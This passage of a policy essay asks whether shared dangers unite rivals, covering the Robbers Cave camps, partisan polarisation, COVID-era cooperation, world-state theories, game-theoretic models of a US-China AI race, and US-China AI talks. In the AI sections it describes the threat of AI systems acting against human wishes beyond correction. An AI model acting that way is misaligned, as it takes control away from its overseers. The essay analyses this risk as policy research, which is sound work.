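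One shared task did not end the hostility between the groups. The boys celebrated together when the water came back, but they were throwing food again at supper. After several days of such tasks, 36.4 per cent of the Rattlers' friendship choices were Eagles, and 23.2 per cent of the Eagles' choices were Rattlers. Unfavourable ratings of the other group fell from 53 to 4.5 per cent among the Rattlers and from 76.9 to 22.6 per cent among the Eagles.

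The two groups became friendly but did not merge, like states that go from war to good relations without uniting. The boys still favoured their own group when choosing friends. If they had ignored group membership, about 47 per cent of the Rattlers' choices and 58 per cent of the Eagles' would have gone to the other side. On the last evening they still performed as separate groups, taking turns to entertain each other with songs and skits.

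Sherif had tried using a common enemy at an earlier camp, in Connecticut in 1949, where two hostile groups played softball together against an outside team. Sherif and colleagues write that this was effective, but they rejected the method for the 1954 experiment because uniting groups against an enemy "necessarily implies widening the area of conflict". Bazar says that the peace of 1949 was only temporary and that the boys then had a new quarrel with a third group.

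The researchers never compared shared tasks and shared enemies under the same conditions, so their results don't establish that shared tasks work better. The water shortage combined a shared task with a possible shared enemy, because the staff told the boys that vandals had tampered with the system in the past, so that they would not blame the camp. The film and the truck are better evidence for shared tasks, because the boys cooperated over them with nobody to be angry at.

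Critics have found larger faults. Sherif abandoned a camp in 1953 because the boys discovered that the staff were manipulating them, though he later blamed "unfavorable conditions". Bazar credits Frances Cherry with drawing attention to this in 1995. The groups in the 1949 camp never resolved their conflict, so only one of the three camps ended in reconciliation. Gina Perry interviewed former campers for *The Lost Boys* (2018) and found that nobody had told them about the experiment. The hostility was also probably easier to end than a dispute over Taiwan or Kashmir, because it was only days old and the boys were of the same race, religion and class.

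The results are hard to apply to states mainly because the camp staff controlled the food, water and transport. They could therefore make sure that solving each problem required both groups and that neither group could exploit the other. In world politics, governments have to arrange these conditions themselves.

The boys' own leaders are easier to compare with the politicians Riker studied. Mason had become leader of the Eagles during the tournament, and like a politician who stood to lose from a union, he kept asking to do things without the Rattlers. The other Eagles followed him less and less as the groups became friends.

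### Do foreign threats bring Americans together?

An external threat should unite Republicans and Democrats more easily than rival states, because they already share a country. In *Does External Threat Bring the Nation Together?* (2025), Sambanis and Lee presented Americans with an external threat and measured how they felt about their country, their party and foreigners. The threat made people identify more strongly with the nation, but mostly through hostility towards the foreign adversary rather than affection for other Americans. They remained as attached to their parties as before, as long as they saw no conflict between party and country.

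Shoppers seem to react similarly outside the laboratory. *Grocery Shopping for America* uses weekly sales of more than 8,000 brands in 1,100 supermarkets and finds that American-sounding brands gained market share after American deaths in war. This is good evidence that threats affect national feeling, since the shoppers did not know anyone was studying them. It does not show that they thought better of the other political party.

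The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested that directly in three ways. She first analyzed speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had at some time caused a security crisis for the United States. A computer program predicted each speaker's party from the words alone, and more accurate predictions meant the parties were further apart. If crises united politicians, the predictions should have become less accurate. The changes were small and inconsistent, between 0.04 and 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a figure from its average). Before 1940, crises tended to go with less partisan speech, but that pattern has since disappeared.

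Myrick then looked at 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 and measured the gap between the parties in their approval of the president. The gap narrowed by 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations during crises. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Divisions in Congress had a much larger effect. When they increased by one standard deviation, the gap among the public widened by 0.75 standard deviations.

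Finally, in June 2019, she gave most of 2,500 American adults a short report about the danger from China, based on real intelligence assessments. Some were told it came from non-partisan experts and others that it came from the Trump administration. The report attributed to experts brought the two parties closer in how threatening they thought China was. Compared with that group, the gap between the parties was about three times as large among people who read no report, and six times as large among those told it came from the Trump administration. No version made people like the other party noticeably more. On a 100-degree scale, the difference between how people felt about their own party and the other shrank by one to three degrees, which could have been chance.

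Other researchers have found much the same about how partisans feel towards each other. Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us and Them*, report that vivid foreign threats do not reduce polarisation by themselves, and argue that leaders of both parties must also agree about the danger. Yeung and Xu found that a threat increased support for a more assertive foreign policy by a similar amount among Democrats and Republicans, whichever party the warning came from. They disagree with Myrick about whether a partisan messenger divides people, but they too found no measurable change in how the parties felt about each other.

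Reading about China for a few minutes is very different from being invaded, so the survey experiments are weak evidence about extreme danger. The Gallup surveys are more useful because the crises were real, and Myrick found some signs that the effect lasted longer when a crisis led to violence. The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced a rare period of agreement between the parties, but within two years both of her historical measures of division had reached the highest levels recorded up to then.

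Reagan's psychological premise is therefore partly true. Threats do make people feel more loyal to a group they already belong to, but the feeling fades quickly and depends heavily on dislike of outsiders. That dislike could still help unite people against aliens, but it is less useful against a danger such as a virus.

### A virus as the common enemy

On 23 March 2020, António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, called for a ceasefire in every war, saying, "Our world faces a common enemy: COVID-19." The virus is the closest thing to Reagan's alien that humanity has faced since he spoke, because it was not human, it spread to almost every country, and no government could ally with it. The World Health Organization (WHO) later estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021.

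The Security Council did not endorse the ceasefire until 1 July, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the WHO. Some armed groups stopped fighting, but seldom for long. The ELN, a Colombian rebel army, declared a truce for April and refused to extend it. Officials also blamed other countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers might have brought the disease to Wuhan, and President Trump called it "the Chinese virus".

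Governments competed for supplies from the start. In early March, Germany and France restricted mask exports, even to other members of the European Union. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with new limits on exports of medical goods or other products.

Vaccines were a harder test, because a dose used in one country can't be used in another. In 2020 the WHO and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX so that rich and poor countries could buy vaccines together. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of the people in each participating country. Many rich governments joined, but they also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, and some reserved enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. In January 2021 the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus,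 said that at least 49 richer countries had administered 39 million doses, while one of the poorest had administered 25 doses.

COVAX depended heavily on a manufacturer in India, and in the spring of 2021 India stopped most vaccine exports to deal with a terrible outbreak at home. COVAX was supposed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it delivered its billionth on 15 January 2022 and had almost reached two billion when it closed at the end of 2023. It was a large and useful aid programme, but it did not achieve its founders' aim of preventing wealth from determining who got vaccines first.

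### A treaty without a new authority

The pandemic did lead governments to negotiate a new institution. On 20 May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, after a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. In a future pandemic, participating manufacturers would make about 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, and would donate at least half of that share. In return, they would get access to samples of dangerous microbes and their genetic data.

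This would be an improvement on COVAX, which had to wait for vaccines behind rich countries that had ordered first. But the agreement creates nothing like a common government. Under its terms, the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans, or to change any country's laws. The United States, the WHO's largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the organization and took no part in the final negotiations. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

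Governments also put off the hardest question, how to exchange samples and vaccines. They left those rules to an annex that they planned to finish by May 2026, and no country can sign the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement. The WHO's tobacco treaty needed only forty ratifications and still took about twenty months to come into force after it opened for signature. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement could not take effect before 2028.

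The European Union did more. In June 2020 its members agreed to let the European Commission negotiate vaccine contracts for them. In July they agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together, much of it for grants to the countries that the pandemic had hurt most. Germany had resisted common borrowing on this scale during the debt crisis ten years earlier. Here a shared danger created fellow feeling, or at least a sense of shared interest, which led to stronger common institutions. But the 27 states already shared a parliament, a court and a central bank, so their case supports Coser's view that danger strengthens existing groups.

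### Was the pandemic a fair test?

A defender of the common-enemy argument could say that the virus was too mild. It killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and most of those who died were old, whereas smallpox killed around three in ten. The danger was also uneven. New Zealand closed its borders and had hardly any deaths in the first two years, while Peru had one of the highest death rates in the world. Most governments also expected the emergency to end once they had vaccines. Parent, whose theory requires an intense, indefinite and symmetrical threat, would not have predicted a union.

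These are good reasons not to treat the pandemic as a refutation. But a deadlier virus would not necessarily have made governments more generous. Suppose 1,000 doses would prevent two deaths in the country that makes them, or six in a poorer country where fewer people have any protection. Sending the doses abroad would also slow the spread of new variants, which would prevent 0.6 deaths in the country that made them. A government that counts only its own citizens would keep the doses. If the virus were ten times as deadly, the doses would prevent 20 deaths at home if kept and 6 deaths at home if sent abroad, so the government would still keep them.

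In this example, the government shares only when its own citizens gain more from doses sent abroad than from doses used at home. That could happen if variants spread more easily, or once most people at risk at home had been vaccinated and another 1,000 doses would prevent, say, only 0.2 deaths there. Rich countries' behaviour fits this quite well, since they gave away far more vaccine from late 2021, when they had plenty. A greater danger would strengthen the argument only if it also made countries more dependent on one another.

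An alien invasion might be a harder test of unity than a virus in one respect, because invaders can make deals and a virus cannot. After Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the people of Tlaxcala first fought the Spaniards, who were about as foreign to them as any people could be. Within weeks they had allied with the Spaniards against their old enemies, the Aztecs, and two years later thousands of Tlaxcalans helped capture the Aztec capital. Reagan's argument depends on aliens offering no such deals, or on every government refusing them.

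Governments have also worked together against smallpox, a much deadlier disease, without forming any closer union. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and both superpowers supported it with vaccine, money and experts during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The campaign resembled Sherif's shared tasks, because no country could be permanently safe from smallpox until every country was rid of it. The two governments still continued to prepare for nuclear war with each other after the campaign ended.

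### Can humanity unite without an outsider?

Some philosophers think that without an alien enemy, a united humanity is impossible in principle. The best known is the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933. In *The Concept of the Political*, first published in the 1920s, he argued that politics depends on the distinction between friend and enemy. In his view, a people exists as a political unit only if it can decide who its enemies are and fight them if necessary. Humanity as a whole cannot go to war, he argued, because the enemies of any human group are also human, which leaves humanity with no enemy, "at least not on this planet".

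Schmitt concluded that the political world will always contain several states, because a state that included everyone would have no enemy and would no longer be political in his sense. He also concluded that a state that claims to fight for humanity is really using the word against its rivals, whom it can then treat as less than human. This warning is worth taking seriously even though Schmitt joined the Nazi Party, which treated people as less than human without claiming to fight for humanity.

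His first conclusion is weaker, because it rests on his definition. A world state with no foreign enemy could still have courts, taxes, elections and fierce disagreements about how to use them, and most people would call that politics. Schmitt could reply that such a state would hold together only while nobody was willing to fight over those disagreements. But this is also true of existing states, and having foreign enemies did not prevent civil war in the United States.

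In *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?* (2005), the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh answered a related argument, which builds on Hegel's idea that a person develops a sense of self only through recognition by other people. The argument is that a group likewise needs recognition by other groups, so humanity, which has no other group to recognise it, could never have an identity of its own. Abizadeh accepts the point about persons but thinks the inference is mistaken, because a group's members can recognise one another as members and recognise the group as theirs, while an individual has no members and needs recognition from other people.

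Abizadeh adds that even if an identity does need a contrast, a group can define itself against its own past or values it rejects instead of living outsiders. Many Germans since 1945, for example, have understood their republic as the opposite of the Nazi state. He shows that an identity for all humanity is coherent, which refutes the claim that it is impossible, but he does not try to show that people will adopt one. The experiments on threat suggest that hostility to outsiders is an easier route to solidarity, though a less attractive one.

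Alexander Wendt went much further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He defines a world state as a single body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It need not have a world army or abolish national governments. He thinks two forces push towards it. Weapons become more destructive, until states can no longer risk war with one another. People and states also struggle for recognition as equals, which they never fully have while a stronger neighbour may attack them.

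Wendt describes five stages, each unstable enough to lead to the next. In the first, states accept no limits on what they may do to one another. In the second, they recognise one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars. In the third, they settle disputes peacefully but have no protection against a state that resorts to force. In the fourth, collective security, they all promise to defend any member that is attacked. But a great power can withdraw its promise at any time, so small states still depend on its goodwill. Only the fifth stage, a common authority that can enforce the rules, ends this dependence.

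He also considers whether a world state could have an identity with nobody outside it. Like Abizadeh, he suggests that it could contrast itself with the past, specifically the age of anarchy and war. Reagan made a similar point to the United Nations when he called war an alien force already on Earth.

Danger still drives much of the process in Wendt's theory, but it is the danger states pose to one another, as in Deudney's argument about nuclear weapons. His evidence is weakest for the last step, in which the great powers must agree to give up the choice of whether to fight, although they have the least to gain from doing so. Wendt expects them to find that they lose more by resisting small states' demands for recognition than by accepting them, perhaps because destructive weapons will spread. That may happen, but a great power could also try to disarm the small states or dominate them, as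 great powers usually have. He guesses that the process will take another one or two centuries, so the failures of 1946 and 2020 are not evidence against his theory, and little that happens before 2100 could be.

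## Would AI risk unite states or make them race? The arguments and models

Advanced AI is the latest danger that people hope might bring rival states together. The main fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that no country wants this. In a July 2025 speech in Shanghai, he said that on this point "the interests of countries around the world are aligned" (Pandaily, *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*).

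Hinton thought governments were unlikely to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos, all of which they can use against one another, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, a news report of the speech archived by News Sniffer. He proposed a network of institutions to guide the development of highly intelligent AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people". In a later interview with GZERO Media (2025), he suggested building AI with something like a mother's instincts, so that it would still care about people once it was more intelligent than they are.

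Richard Danzig, a former American secretary of the navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that armed forces would sometimes lose control of complex new technologies, and that deterrence could not prevent this because it discourages attacks, not accidents. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the phrase "technology roulette" to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. If Danzig is right, a government has a selfish reason to want its rival's engineers to be careful, because it should fear the rival's accidents as well as its attacks.

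Reagan imagined people forgetting their differences, while Hinton's and Danzig's arguments require only that states share one interest, even as they remain rivals. The Cold War offers some support for this. Each superpower would have preferred the other to have no nuclear weapons, but once both had them, each wanted the other's government to keep tight control over launches (Aspen Institute, 2024). NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* similarly suggests that a shared instinct for self-preservation could make cooperation on AI possible even where formal regulation fails.

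### The danger comes from the states' own projects

A government that fears losing control of AI has to restrain its own laboratories rather than send an army against an enemy, but those laboratories could also bring it wealth and military power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. Each therefore has a reason to race, meaning to develop AI faster and less cautiously than it would if its rivals held back.

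In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post. He argued that governments that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to fear it would also believe that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. This is a serious problem for the common-enemy argument, because the belief that leads states to fear AI also gives them a reason to build it first.

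People who share that belief can still disagree about what to fear most. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) separates experts who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else from those who expect humanity to lose control of it. Both groups expect rapid progress and enormously powerful systems, but they differ mainly on whether developers could keep such a system under control. A government that thinks developers could keep control will see a rival's laboratory as the nearer threat, much as American and Soviet leaders in 1946 feared each other more than the bomb.

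Some advocates of racing also say that it would make AI safer. Aschenbrenner thought that a country with a comfortable lead could spend part of it on safety at the critical moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumes the United States could get that far without China starting a war to stop it, and would then choose to slow down. Another argument is that researchers need the most advanced systems in order to learn how to control them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that this may be true but point out that if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task.)

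### The same game with a small risk and a large one

Game theorists have two standard models of this choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The assurance game is also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

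An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the risk can turn one game into the other. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. Winning a race is worth 10 and losing one is worth −5, and if both race, each wins half the time. If either state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p* and lowers both states' payoffs by 100.

A state that races against a restrained rival can expect

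10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This is more than 4 only if *p* is below 6/110, or about 5.5 per cent. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma below that level, but at higher values of *p* neither gains by racing while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is stable.

Mutual racing is also stable. When its rival races, a state's expected payoff is 2.5 − 102.5*p* if it races too and −5 − 95*p* if it does not. Racing is better unless catastrophe is certain, because in this version of the game the second racer does not increase the risk and might win.

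| What this state does | What its rival does | Its payoff if *p* is 1% | Its payoff if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 8.9 | −1 |
| Races | Races | 1.5 | −7.75 |
| Holds back | Races | −5.95 | −14.5 |

States reach the better outcome in the assurance game only if they trust each other enough. With *p* at 6 per cent, a state should hold back only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that its rival will. At 10 per cent it needs to be 57 per cent sure, and at 20 per cent only 27 per cent sure. Shared danger therefore makes restraint easier, as in the common-enemy argument, but only for governments that agree the danger is large.

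The harm a state would suffer from losing the race does not affect the 5.5 per cent threshold, because a state whose rival is holding back cannot lose. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point against a writer who claimed that the chance of catastrophe would have to be well above 50 per cent for restraint to make sense. In the post's model, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. But the fear of losing does make states harder to reassure. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 5 in the invented example, a state that put *p* at 10 per cent would have to be 84 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 57 per cent.

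### When the two states disagree

Suppose that one state believes *p* is 10 per cent, the other believes it is 1 per cent, and each knows what the other thinks. The confident state races, because at 1 per cent it does better by racing whatever its rival does. The worried state would hold back if it could rely on its rival to do the same. Because it knows its rival will race, it compares −7.75 for racing with −14.5 for holding back, and races too. Each state ends up worse off, by its own estimate, than if neither had raced.

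Restraint becomes stable only if the confident state raises its estimate of the danger above 5.5 per cent. Convincing the worried state that the danger is even greater would change nothing. Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors judge a risk separately and the least cautious one decides the outcome for all.

So far the example has assumed that two racers are no more dangerous than one. This is probably too optimistic, since a state that thinks its rival is close behind has more reason to skip safety tests. Suppose that a single racer brings a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state that yields to it can expect −5 − 95 × 0.06, or −10.7. If the state races too, raising the total risk to *q*, it can expect 2.5 − 102.5*q*. Yielding is better if *q* is above about 13 per cent. In that case each state should hold back whatever the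 other does, because racing against a restrained rival is worth only 3.4 at 6 per cent risk, and neither has to trust the other.

The game would be worse if the first racer created less risk. If one racer brought a 3 per cent risk and two brought 12 per cent, each state would want to be the only one racing, but would give way to a rival that was certain to race. Each government would then have a reason to appear reckless, in the hope that the other would back down.

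### How the published papers reach restraint

Four papers written between December 2024 and October 2026 argue that racing is against states' own interests. They are not independent, because the philosopher Leonard Dung helped write the three later ones, which all cite the earliest, *The Manhattan Trap*.

Katzke and Futerman start from what advocates of racing believe. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, a state that lost control of its superintelligence would face disaster, because the system could overpower any army. The advance would also have to be very sudden, or rivals would keep up, and a sudden advance would leave little time to learn how to control the system.

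A rival that expected the leading state to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI might bomb the leader's data centres. If the rival's spies could steal the technology instead, it would have less reason to attack, but the leader would lose its lead. Even a successful American project would give the few people who ran it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the others would too.

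The weak step is the paper's claim that any "non-negligible" chance of these disasters would make both states prefer restraint. In the invented example, each state would still race despite a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is far from negligible. One of the paper's own examples points the same way. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. Two entries in the paper's payoff table also seem to be the wrong way round. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the table makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, so there would be no dilemma.

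Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept most of the racers' assumptions at first, and use a series of decision matrices to show where they disagree. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and mutual racing 2, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They then make three changes:

- They lower mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste increases several separate risks, including war and misuse as well as loss of control. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.
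- They lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance. A state might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing against a restrained rival is now no better than holding back.
- They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The game is now a stag hunt.

They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers. But much of the result depends on the last change, which partly assumes the cooperation that the argument is meant to justify. They also apply the added risk of catastrophe only when both states race, although a lone racer can lose control too. Including that possibility would have strengthened their case, because it is what makes restraint stable in the invented example.

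Their doubts about dominance are more useful. If winning the race in the invented example were worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold for restraint would fall from 5.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Governments might therefore be easier to restrain if they expected less from winning, even if they feared AI no more than before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic because one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

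### A leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed formal model of the four. Each of two states chooses either to race or to pause and make its systems as safe as possible. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. The paper bases the 15 per cent on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Payoffs are scaled so that winning safely is worth 1. The outcome depends on how much worse it is to lose, how far ahead one state is, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be.

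If two evenly matched states are fairly sure superintelligence can be built, and the loser of the race gets nothing, the paper's formulas imply that mutual pausing becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would keep pausing while its rival raced only if a catastrophe were at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed gives a racer less of an advantage.

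In this model, a state can gain by pausing while its rival races, because it still has some chance of winning, about 18 per cent when the two are evenly matched, and its victory would be safe. In the simplest version of the invented example, a state never gains by pausing while its rival races.

Unequal states can end up in what the paper calls Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the laggard would win only 12 per cent of the time if both paused, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning to about 38 per cent, which is worth the added danger. The leader still does best by pausing, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to cause a catastrophe itself. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will pause doesn't help, since the laggard races because it expects the leader to pause.

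The model's weakest assumption is that a pause removes all risk but still ends with one of the two states winning. That describes a slow and perfectly safe race, not a ban on superintelligence, and a state that expected to lose the race might refuse to pause. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states know the cost of a catastrophe. They leave differing beliefs about that cost for later work, though such differences were enough to make both states race in the invented example.

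The paper argues that governments are becoming more worried, citing public warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since November 2023. But a government can fund a safety institute and still race. The university group behind the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more careful in *The Selfish Moratorium*, where it says that whether the conditions for a pause now hold is "a separate question".

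Rendall and colleagues, who use no formal model, assume that AI as capable as people may arrive within decades or sooner and that superintelligence could follow quickly. They argue that a race would then expose the United States to three dangers: China might win, the competition might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They conclude that the United States should work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking China into a race it does not yet appear to have joined.

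That conclusion rests heavily on China's intentions, which they judge mainly from its public statements and behaviour. Even if they are right about China, its restraint gives the United States a reason to hold back only in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival's restraint makes racing more attractive. President Trump, whom they quote as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", might see an opportunity in evidence that China was not racing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also consider mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. Their argument, like those of the four papers, depends on both governments believing that the danger is large enough.

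### Does AI risk fit Parent's theory?

None of these papers examines whether AI would lead states to merge. Parent's theory can help judge whether it would, because he expects states to unite voluntarily only when they face a threat that is intense but not overwhelming, has no clear end, and affects them all about equally.

AI risk fits Parent's requirement of a lasting danger quite well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people could lose control of AI, or misuse it, long after the first general systems appear. Better algorithms and cheaper chips will also let more groups build dangerous systems. But a government that expects to win a race soon may see the danger as a short period of risk before lasting security. Parent would not expect such a government to give up its independence.

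The intensity of the threat from AI is harder to judge. Human extinction would be as bad as any threat could be, but a leader who puts its probability at 1 per cent may not feel seriously threatened. The danger could also become obvious too late. If AI systems began improving themselves rapidly, governments might have only months to respond. The Philadelphia delegates needed four months to draft the US Constitution, and it took another nine for enough states to ratify it.

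A complete loss of control over AI would harm all states almost equally, since none could rely on another for protection, but their incentives differ. A leader in AI can hope to win the race, a laggard may fear the leader more than the technology, and most countries would suffer in a catastrophe without ever having had a chance of winning. Atomic weapons created similarly unequal incentives in 1946.

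Parent's three properties do not cover one further difference. He explains unions as a way of combining strength against an enemy. Two states that merged their AI projects would have more computing power, but this would not protect them from losing control of AI and could bring the danger closer. The merger would make them safer only by ending the contest between them. This is Hamilton's reason for union rather than Jay's, and it fits Deudney's theory better than Riker's or Parent's.

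Deudney would still worry about the resulting government. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 article by him and Devanshu Singh when they question whether democratic institutions could restrain anyone who controlled a superintelligence. A world government that controlled one would have no foreign rivals to check it, and its own citizens might be unable to restrain it.

### What states could do without merging

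Niou and Ordeshook's theory implies that states will not accept the burdens of union if a looser arrangement is good enough. For AI, the main looser options are a treaty, mutual deterrence, a joint project and shared safety research.

A treaty could solve the assurance game by letting each state check that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because of its demand for electricity, chips and researchers. They also say it would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is doubtful, because companies develop the most capable systems for paying customers, and the same data centres can serve those customers or train a more powerful model. The American consultants of 1946 faced the same problem in telling nuclear power programmes apart from bomb programmes.

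Penalties could also make a treaty work when the risk alone is too small to make restraint stable. In the invented example with *p* at 3 per cent, racing against a restrained rival is worth 6.7 and holding back is worth 4. If inspectors had a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat, any penalty above 4.5 would make cheating the worse choice. But the penalty would have to come before the cheat gained a decisive military advantage, because after that it could ignore sanctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour treaties with verification and enforcement, but note that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. They expect large computing centres to remain relatively easy to monitor, although better algorithms may eventually let developers do more with less equipment.

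Deterrence does not require states to trust each other. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They would start with covert action and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow AI development only temporarily, because algorithms would keep improving. If defences against sabotage became very good, states could stop a rival's project only with missiles, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one data centre could start a nuclear war. The threat also works only if rivals believe it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, although they think a state might attack if an opponent's AI were visibly improving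 itself.

Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues go furthest, proposing that a single international organisation carry out all advanced AI research, as the proposed atomic authority would have done for nuclear explosives. Its members would have no reason to cut corners to beat one another. But they would have to agree on who controlled the results, and the leading state would have to give up its lead. The atomic plan also proposed spreading the facilities across many countries. This would give less protection with AI, because a departing member could take a copy of the most advanced model and run it in its own data centres.

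Sharing safety research requires much less of governments. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues hope that states will share ways of controlling AI for the same reason, since none wants its rivals to lose control. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, Raimondo (2026) also wants the United States to work with China on the risks, while outcompeting it. Both proposals are close to Hinton's, and they could work even if neither state slowed its AI development.

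But partial success in making AI safer could weaken each state's incentive to hold back. Suppose shared research cut *p* from 8 to 4 per cent in the invented example. If the states were racing anyway, each state's payoff would rise from −5.7 to −1.6. If they had been holding back, the lower risk would make racing worthwhile for each, and both payoffs could fall from 4 to −1.6. A treaty would therefore become more important as AI became somewhat safer, until the risk was so low that racing no longer mattered much.

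A common government could in principle do all of this, since it could inspect every laboratory and punish violations without foreign governments' permission. To form one, the United States and China would have to give up control of their armies as well as their AI projects, and none of the four papers suggests that they should.

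## What the United States and China have done about AI risk

By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. An American official said they had also agreed to keep people in charge of major military decisions. Neither government had agreed to slow AI development, and they had not attempted anything as ambitious as a union or a joint AI project.

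### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting ended without an agreement. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

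*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. If that is right, the talks achieved more than they seemed to. But the statement required little of either side. The United States had already adopted human control of nuclear launches as policy in 2022, and no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risk again until 2026.

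Some Chinese experts wanted to resume the talks. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for this at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at a conference in Munich in February. In April the American company Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic restricted access to it, but governments had to expect that other developers would soon build similar models. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank, cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing.

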